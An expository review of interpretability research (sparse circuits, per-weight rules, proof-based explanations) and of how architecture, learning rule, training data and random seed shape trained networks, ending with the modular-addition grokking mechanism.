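Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid superposition by changing how they trained the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit therefore had only a few connections, which made the models less likely to spread a concept over many units.

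They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer computes one value for whether a token is a quotation mark and another for whether the mark is double or single. To close the quotation, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark, then copies the second value to predict the matching mark. An engineer could write this circuit by hand from the description. Lillicrap and Kording's intermediate-language test requires the same for a whole network, whereas this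 circuit covers one small skill.

Another task was to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a simple list. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake.

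Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the full model made them. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is a good result for mechanistic interpretability, because they used their description of the circuit to predict errors in new cases, and what they learned from a readable network also held for ordinary ones. No one would have thought to try longer lists just from knowing that the models were trained to predict Python code.

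Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, only nine of which this task uses, so a full description would also have to explain what the other 32 do.

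Finding a circuit is itself difficult. A network with only 300 parts has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, subsets, so nobody could try them all to find the smallest one that works. Gao and colleagues instead used a form of gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. This is much faster, but it left in some parts that made almost no difference, which the researchers had to remove by hand. The number of subsets doesn't rule out a fast and reliable method, but it does mean that when researchers present a circuit as the smallest, they usually can't be certain that it is.

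### Explaining one weight at a time

Anyone who wants to describe a whole network needs to know how much of it can be described. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, investigated this by sampling individual weights. They set each sampled weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

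To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied and removed it everywhere else. The rule passed if this undid at least three-quarters of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere, and if doing the reverse undid no more than a quarter. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applied would pass. Finally, it had to keep working reliably on ten new samples of text.

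In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed on new text. The figure was 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the second, and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. But 12% of the Pythia weights had seemed to pass on the text that the rules came from, so it is evidently easy to write a convincing description that fails on new text.

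Dense models may have describable parts despite their low figures. If a dense model spreads each concept over many weights, a single weight is the wrong thing to describe. The figures for sparse models are more informative because researchers designed those models to be readable, yet about 85% of their working weights lack a short description that holds up under testing. Some of those weights may have too little effect for anyone to measure when they matter.

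### Proving that an explanation is good enough

An explanation can pass experimental tests and still miss something important, because no one can test every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter standard of using the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If the explanation is good, the proof should be short and the guaranteed accuracy should be close to the network's actual accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

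Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time, and all worked in much the same way. An attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next lower whole number, and copies what it attends to. Given 10, 25, 40 and 41, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so the network answers 41.

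There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The researchers used what they knew about the mechanism to construct proofs that needed far less calculation.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's pathways separately and ignore the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
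| Also rely on the details of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third saves more but guarantees much less, because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. The networks contain many small irregularities that look like noise, and in practice these mostly cancel out or don't matter. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, accuracy stayed at 99.9%. But unless someone can explain the irregularities, a short proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer at once.

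"It attends to the largest number and copies it" therefore describes these networks well, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee. The problem gets worse in larger networks, where the worst-case errors of one part feed into the next and accumulate. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle. They studied one-layer networks, and Trinity Large has 60 layers.

The researchers point out that networks with similar training and performance may have very different weights, so a summary based only on the architecture and training procedure would have to leave out a lot about a particular network. The 151 networks in their experiment turned out to be alike, but the researchers had to look inside them to find that out.

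### Complete descriptions and useful ones

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a trained network they need to explain. Some still aim for a complete description, while others would settle for a partial one that serves a particular purpose. Several pursue both aims in the same paper.

The main reason for wanting completeness is safety. Olah wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Tests of average performance can't establish this, because the model might lie only in situations that nobody has tested. If researchers had a complete list of the model's features, he suggests, they might in some sense be able to check all of its possible behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says the research direction has a significant chance of failing.

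A partial description would not be enough for this purpose. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method would quite likely miss an important dangerous computation, so searching a model and finding nothing would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

Olah also argues that it is risky to look for one expected mechanism and ignore the rest. An image classifier has a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes just before the layer that detects dogs' heads. A researcher who searches the earlier layer for a dog detector will find signals that predict dogs very well, and may conclude that the layer contains one. Someone who had described everything in that layer wouldn't make this mistake.

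Gao and colleagues say that explaining everything one of the most capable models does would take a prohibitive amount of computation. They suggest that researchers could reduce it by "seeking to understand less", which would mean training a sparse network to match a dense one only on a narrow range of situations, such as those involving deception or refusals. They tried a general version of this matching on a small dense model. By adjusting one value in the sparse network and translating the change back to the dense model, they made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

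Another reason is that a complete description may not exist in a form people could use. Gao and colleagues say their ultimate goal is to understand a model's computations fully, but they allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

AI systems might read descriptions that are too long for people. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim already rely on a language model to write their rules. Olah thinks this approach could become very important, but he would rather not depend on it, because people would then be trusting one AI system to check whether another is safe. A description that only a machine can follow also fails the first test of understanding, which is that a person can state it briefly.

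Which side is right depends on what the description is for. If a hospital wants to know why its network misread one X-ray, a description of the few circuits involved could be enough, and present methods can sometimes provide one. To be sure the network has no hidden fault, the hospital would need to know about all the circuits, including those that have never caused trouble, and nobody can yet describe a large model that completely.

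### Where this leaves the 2019 premise

Lillicrap and Kording remarked that they could explain a trained network only by pointing to its weights. That is still nearly true of a whole network, but researchers can now explain some of what a network does. They can say how a small model closes a quotation, why it miscounts brackets, and how a commercial model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They have checked these explanations by intervening on the models.

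A whole network may therefore be hard to summarize even though many of its parts are not. No one can briefly explain how the human body works either, but medical students learn it organ by organ, and a doctor can treat an overdose without knowing how the inner ear works. Lillicrap and Kording's argument leaves out describing the network in parts, and such descriptions explain aspects of how it works that the training recipe does not.

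This option depends on whether a network's parts are separate enough to study one at a time, as organs mostly are. A network's parts often aren't that separate. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, and even in Gao and colleagues' sparse models, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other work.

It also matters whether the same parts appear in different networks. If they do, researchers can apply what they learn from one model to the next. Olah reports that many features recur across image classifiers. Dense models also shared the sparse model's trouble with long lists. If most circuits in language models were unique to one network, researchers would have to start over with every release. Olah thinks they would then have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

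## How much each component, the data and chance decide

Lillicrap and Kording's argument also depends on how consistently training produces the same result. The objective, learning rule and architecture explain a network only as far as they determine what it becomes. If two networks share all three and still work differently, something else must cause the difference, perhaps the data or the random seed. Researchers can test this directly by changing one factor, holding the others constant and comparing the trained networks.

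### Changing the architecture

A diffusion model is a network trained to recover photographs from copies with random noise added. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If no more randomness is added along the way, the starting noise determines a given model's image, so researchers can give two models the same noise and check whether they produce the same image.

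Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave seven diffusion models the same 10,000 noise inputs and compared the images they produced. All seven had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Most were U-Nets, which shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again, but one was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Some also differed in their training objective or in how noise was added to the photographs. A program for detecting copied pictures scored how alike two models' images were, and a score above 0.6 counted as a match. Even the least similar pair of models matched on 70% of the inputs.

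The objective accounts for part of this agreement. If the score is the squared error, the best guess at the original is the average of all the originals that could lie behind the noisy version, weighted by how probable each is. Suppose the training set has only two images, each a single pixel, with brightness 2 and 8. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 has turned one of them into 6. The weights are e^(−(6−2)²/8) = 0.135 for the first image and e^(−(6−8)²/8) = 0.607 for the second, so the best guess is

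(0.135 × 2 + 0.607 × 8) / (0.135 + 0.607) ≈ 6.9

This is the best guess whatever the architecture. With weaker noise, of standard deviation 1, the best guess for a reading of 6 is about 7.98, almost exactly the second training image.

A model that always made the best guess for its training set could only reproduce its training images. Zhang and colleagues found that models with small training sets do this, and they agree because they have all memorised the same images. With larger training sets, the agreement first fell and then returned, but on images that were not in the training set. These models had not reached the optimum for their training data, yet they all missed it in nearly the same way. The objective can't explain that without some inductive bias that U-Nets and transformers share.

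Architecture mattered more when Zhang and colleagues had the models fill in the missing part of a picture. Different U-Nets still produced similar results, as did different transformers, but the similarity between the two kinds dropped noticeably. One explanation they suggest, but did not test, is that this task gives the networks inputs unlike those in training.

Other image generators, including generative adversarial networks, don't pair noise with images consistently. One explanation is that their objective measures only whether the images look like the training set as a whole, and many pairings would satisfy it. This is simpler than Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which is that these generators have learned the data poorly. The architecture's influence therefore depends on how many solutions the objective allows.

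### Replacing gradient descent

The experiment with shuffled labels showed that a network can fit its training data and still fail on new cases. So something else must favour the solutions that generalise. Gradient descent is an obvious candidate, and the cleanest test is to replace it with a learning rule that isn't biased towards any of the solutions that fit the data.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) analysed the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks weights at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run this on a large network, but a counting argument explains why it can work. Suppose that one setting in a million computes the right function. A setting that errs on a tenth of new cases has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, of getting 200 random training examples right by luck. Even if almost all the other settings erred this often,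 the right settings would outnumber them by about 1,400 to 1 among those that fit. With only 100 examples, a lucky fit is far more likely, and the wrong settings could outnumber the right ones by about 27 to 1.

The right settings are so common because a large network has many ways to imitate a small one. If a small network can do the task, a few units of the large network can do the same work, and the remaining units can have almost any weights as long as the working units and the output ignore them. Madhow and Wang prove that if a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fitting setting of a network of width W and depth D will usually have an error of at most about

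w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a large network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a small one 10 wide and 3 deep, the product is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. So the guarantee begins at a few hundred thousand examples, or more once the omitted factors are back, instead of many millions.

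This bias comes from the architecture, since the learning rule has none. But the theorem doesn't cover tasks that no small network can do, and recognising cats may be one of them. As evidence from practice, Madhow and Wang cite Chiang and colleagues' (2023) observation that networks generalise under many different objectives and learning rules.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary version of gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. It measured how often each input-output function appeared when standard networks were trained repeatedly until they made no errors on the training set. It then compared these frequencies with estimates of how often the same functions would appear among random weights that also fit the training set. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely. The paper concludes that SGD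 is not the primary source of inductive bias, but allows that the choice of learning rule has second-order effects.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that those effects deserve more attention. ("Optimizer" is the usual name for a learning rule in this literature.) They trained a small network on three tasks in succession. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a different fixed way. They repeated this with three optimizers and ten random seeds, and for each seed all three optimizers started from the same weights. SGD and AdamW adjust each weight based largely on its own slope. The third optimizer, Shampoo, also estimates how changing one weight alters the slopes of others.

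The networks trained with Shampoo did best on average over the three tasks. Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to less forgetting of earlier tasks, because they had stopped training on each task when its test error was lowest. The internal activity of the Shampoo networks also varied along fewer independent directions. In a second experiment, a network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, a close relative of AdamW, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some of its skill on the earlier pairs.

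These networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe the examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The examples don't contradict the sampling results, which concern new cases of a single task. Two networks can be equally accurate on one task while storing it differently, and the difference may appear only when they learn another.

Pascanu and colleagues also point out that the line between learning rule and architecture is partly a convention. One published method keeps most weights near zero by raising each weight to a power before the network uses it, which changes the architecture. Leaving the architecture alone and scaling each weight's updates by a power of its size gives the same result. The two-weight network is ambiguous in the same way, since it learns exactly like a single weight whose steps grow with its size. So there may be no fact about how much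 of a network is due to its architecture and how much to its learning rule, even when the two together determine a great deal.

### Changing the training text

Language models allow a sharper comparison because researchers can track a model's error on general text alongside its error on test questions. Both fall during training, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. A change that only speeds up training moves the model further along the same curve, while a change that puts it on a different curve has altered what the model has learned by the time it reaches a given error on general text.

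*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training text moved models to a clearly different curve. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which reads text while updating a running summary of fixed size, made very little difference. Changing the model size or the length of text the model reads at once also made little difference. The table gives the paper's results for six models with about 420 million weights each, after 8 billion tokens of training.

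| Training text | Architecture | Average error on general text | Average error on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web pages, and the Pile contains text from many kinds of sources. The two Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 perform almost equally well on general text, but their scores on the test questions differ by 0.87. Switching architecture changes that score by at most 0.16. Two-thirds of the 0.87 difference comes from one test, MMLU, which consists of exam questions. The C4 model did slightly better on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

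This study provides little evidence about learning rules. Models trained with plain Adam generally failed to converge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left them out. The remaining models all used AdamW, with different learning rates, schedules and penalties on large weights. These variants are so similar that an effect of the learning rule would be hard to detect.

That problem affects any attempt to rank the factors. Whether rain or soil has more effect on the size of a harvest depends on how much each varies between the fields being compared. Llama and Mamba both came out of a long search for architectures that predict text well. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues had included one-layer transformers, which can't form the usual induction heads, architecture would probably have mattered much more. They found that the choice of data matters more than the choice among *good* architectures, which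 is useful to developers but isn't a general measure of how much each factor shapes a network.

### Should data count as a fourth component?

In one sense, the three components already include the data, because the objective is an average over the training examples. Changing the examples changes the function that training minimises. A defender of the 2019 position could therefore reply to the table above that FineWeb-Edu and C4 give two different objectives.

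If the objective includes the training data, the three components determine much more about the finished network, but they are no longer easy to state. "Predict the next token" is a short description, while "minimise the average error on these eight billion tokens" is short only because it refers to a dataset too large for anyone to read.

It is better to treat data as a fourth component and summarise it, as Hasson and colleagues' work suggested. The controlled comparisons suggest what the summary should include. In Zhang and colleagues' diffusion models, the number of training photographs determined whether a model of a given size memorised images or generated new ones. For the language models, the source of the text was enough to identify the curve. Removing duplicate documents from the Pile also shifted the curve slightly, so a good summary would include how the developers cleaned the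 text. To find out whether a model can give the year of a particular battle, someone would still have to search the data.

### Changing only the random seed

Suppose the bus company's records all come from a town where buses stop once per kilometre. A rule of three minutes per kilometre fits them perfectly, and so does three minutes per stop, or one minute per kilometre plus two per stop. For a new express route of 20 kilometres with 2 stops, these rules predict 60 minutes, 6 minutes and 24 minutes. The records contain no evidence for one rule over the others, and the one a network learns may depend on its random starting weights.

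D'Amour and colleagues (2022) drew attention to this problem, which they called underspecification. A training procedure can yield many networks that score equally well on familiar cases but differ on others. For example, the text classifiers that Saphra studied fell into clusters that generalised differently. This problem mattered to companies that chose models by their test scores, because the scores did not reflect these differences.

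The most systematic evidence for language models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* added nine training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size. Runs of the same size used the same objective, learning rule, architecture and collection of documents, and differed only in their starting weights and the order and grouping of the documents.

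Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same from seed to seed, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Late in training, kappa (agreement between models, corrected for chance) was about 0.5. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions and disagree on the other 37.5%, even though they share a training recipe and get similar scores.

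This agreement can't be compared directly with that of the diffusion models, although it looks much weaker. A multiple-choice test turns a slight preference for one option into a whole answer, so two models with nearly equal probabilities can give different answers. These were also small, weak models that did no better than guessing on some of the tests. Agreement may well be higher among more capable models, which less often give two options nearly equal probabilities. Training a very large model from ten different seeds would settle this, but it would cost ten times as much as training it once.

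Chance sometimes affected the average too. Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had sudden jumps in error and finished with clearly lower accuracy. No run at the smaller sizes did. Statistics such as the weights' typical size and spread began to deviate in these two runs well before their test scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, and by then a developer would have spent most of the money. Because each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the documents, the experiment can't separate their effects.

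### Do capable networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives and data are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. This is close to saying that seeds, architectures and even kinds of data matter less and less as networks improve, so that they affect how soon a network reaches its final form but not what that form is. The name alludes to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, as networks see only the photographs and sentences that the world produces.

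Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs the two lists shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another.

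They give two reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, which is Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle again. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) casts doubt on some of the evidence for the hypothesis. It found that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Width contributes to this because chance resemblances add up when a network represents each picture with thousands of numbers and there are only a thousand pictures. Depth contributes because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best of 1,600 comparisons tends to be higher than the best of 300.

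Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and measure the similarity again, many times. Whatever similarity survives shuffling is chance. If s is the original score and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw similarity of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

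Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that uses the similarity between every pair of pictures, the correlation between the two models' similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks come to agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

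Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be other vehicles, because there is nothing more similar to find. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among 15 million pictures instead. A vision model could then find cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, stayed about as similar as before. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when each list was enlarged to cover a fixed 1% of the collection. This suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

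Some similarity between networks may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the resemblance to the shared architecture and concludes that training drives the models apart. But width inflates CKA, so part of the 0.864 could be an artefact. The study also found that models that represented a problem similarly could still reason about it differently.

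Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain that the verdicts conflict because some kinds of agreement imply others, but not the reverse. Two networks that assign the same distances to every pair of pictures must also agree on which pictures are neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours and disagree on distances. The paper arranges such criteria in a hierarchy, with the Platonic claim at the top and most of its evidence near the bottom. On present evidence, the recipe still matters for much of what a network represents, even if different recipes lead to roughly the same categories.

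### Why the answer depends on the level

The studies above examined different properties of a network, some of which leave out more detail than others. Many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change any output. So the seed almost completely determines the individual weights, even if the recipe determines everything else. Many functions also have the same average error, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different questions, so the average error can be predictable even when the individual answers aren't.

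Training constrains what a network does with inputs like those it has seen, while architecture, learning rule and seed have more influence on what it does with unfamiliar inputs. This is the most likely reason why U-Nets and transformers drew the same pictures from noise but filled in missing parts differently. The same reasoning applies to the bus company's express route. Training constrains internal representations only partly, since two networks can give the same outputs from quite different internal activity, and whether their representations count as alike depends on the measure.

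| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Architecture and training procedure | Training photographs, starting noise | Share of inputs giving matching images | At least 70%; lower between U-Nets and transformers when filling in pictures |
| Madhow and Wang | Learning rule, replaced by a random draw | Architecture, data | Proven limit on error | About w × d × W × D / n, if a small network explains the data |
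| *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* | Learning rule, compared with random weights that fit | Architecture, data | Probability of each function | Close correlation |
| Pascanu and colleagues | Learning rule | Starting weights, architecture, data | Forgetting; spread of internal activity | Less of both with Shampoo |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Training text or architecture, one at a time | Most other settings | Error on test questions | Up to 0.87 from text at nearly equal general error; at most 0.16 from architecture, in the six models above |
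| van der Wal and colleagues | Random seed | Objective, learning rule, architecture, documents | Accuracy; agreement on answers | Similar accuracy in 48 of 50 runs; kappa about 0.5 |
| Gröger and colleagues | Models of different sizes and kinds | Captioned pictures | Correlation of similarity with ability, after correction | 0.45 with CKA; about 0.85 with nearest neighbours |
| Koepke and colleagues | Number of pictures searched | Pair of models | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 13.5% among 1,024 pictures; 0.8% among 15 million |

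## What has been derived about networks without reading their weights

If the objective, architecture and data determine something about a network, a theorist should be able to derive it on paper and check it against trained networks. Researchers have tried this with small networks that do modular addition, transformers that predict the output of a simple random source, and diffusion models that generate small images. The addition networks are the best test, because Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already worked out in detail how one of them computes its answers, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

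### How a small transformer adds

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count restarts after 12. With a modulus of p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking.

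From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing:

1. It gives each number a position on a circle. The number a gets the coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. If k is 2, each number is two places on from the last.
2. It combines the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines.
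3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. It adds up these cosines for several values of k and picks the c with the largest total.

This works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. The table shows the cosines for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2.

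| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total for k = 1 and 2 | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

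A single frequency always gives the right answer the highest score, but sometimes by a small margin. With a modulus of 113 and k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two cosines gives the right answer a total of 2 and the wrong one about 0.008.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues replaced its outputs with a weighted sum of the five matching cosines, its error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse, and removing any other frequency did no harm. The mechanism also began forming long before the network's accuracy jumped, growing steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400 while the network was still answering the training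 pairs partly from memory.

### Deriving the circle from the objective

Nanda and colleagues explained how the network adds, but not why training produced cosines when a network could add in many other ways. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues derived the cosines for a simplified network without looking at trained weights.

Morwani and colleagues base their argument on the margin. For each input pair, they take the output for the right answer minus the highest output for a wrong one, and the margin is the smallest of these differences. A network can always increase its margin by enlarging all its weights, so margins must be compared between networks with the same total size of weights. An earlier theorem shows that if the training objective is cross-entropy plus a very small penalty on large weights, the weights that minimise it have close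 to the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues therefore looked for the network with the largest margin.

Each unit in their network adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the total, and multiplies it by a weight for each answer c:

(uₐ + v_b)² × w_c = (uₐ² + v_b² + 2uₐv_b) × w_c

Only the term 2uₐv_b depends on both inputs. If the weights u and v vary as cosines, this term contains the cosine of the sum, because 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). Other units with shifted cosines can cancel the unwanted parts.

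A unit does best with cosine weights because a cosine has a single frequency. Any list of weights can be split into waves of different frequencies, as a chord can be split into notes. Morwani and colleagues proved that a unit's average lead over the wrong answers is a sum with one term for each frequency, and that each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in u, v and w. The unit's weight budget limits the sum of the squares of those strengths. If a unit divides its budget equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 of what it would be with one frequency, so each product falls to 0.71³, or about 0.35. The two products add up to 0.71, whereas a unit with a single frequency gets 1.

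The table for modulus 7 shows how the units should share out the frequencies. In the first column, the cosines for the wrong answers add up to −1 and average −1/6, so the right answer's average lead is 7/6, or about 1.17. The average lead is the same for the other two frequencies. But the margin depends on the smallest lead. If the whole budget goes to k = 1, the smallest lead is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Splitting the budget equally between k = 1 and k = 2 raises the smallest lead to 0.80. With a third of the budget on each frequency, all the wrong answers tie, and the smallest lead is 1.17. The smallest lead can't exceed the average, so no network of this kind can do better.

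The theorem predicts that every unit in the best network has one frequency and that all (p − 1)/2 frequencies appear. Morwani and colleagues trained such networks, including some with a modulus of 71. The margin approached the predicted value, each unit had almost all its strength in one frequency, and every frequency appeared. When they replaced squaring with the more common cut-off at zero and used an ordinary penalty on weights, each unit typically had about 90% of its strength in its main frequency.

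The derivation came ten months after the observation it explains, so Morwani and colleagues knew what they were trying to derive. They also chose conditions that made the proof possible. Their network has one layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units and an unusual penalty that lets units divide the budget without losing total output. It trains on every pair, and the proof assumes that training finds the best weights. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had enough units, but those units used a cut-off at zero instead of squaring, and the transformer trained on only some of the pairs, with an ordinary weight penalty. Because training on every pair leaves no unseen pairs, the theorem also can't explain why a network that saw only 30% of the pairs found the general method.

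Even so, the result adds to what Nanda and colleagues saw, because it gave a new numerical prediction, the size of the margin, which experiments confirmed. Morwani and colleagues also constructed weights that answer every pair correctly without specialising by frequency. Those weights have a smaller margin, and training didn't arrive at them. It therefore takes this objective and architecture, as well as the task, to force the network to use cosines.

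### Which frequencies appear, and how many

Nanda and colleagues trained the same transformer with four other random seeds. All five networks added by the same method, but with different frequencies.

| Training run | Frequencies used, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No theory could predict these lists from the objective, architecture and task, because the frequencies are interchangeable in the task. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, and multiplying every number by 3 gives 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true. The same relabelling turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 3. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so the relabelling makes no difference to it. Only the random starting weights and the choice of training pairs can favour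 frequency 14 over frequency 15.

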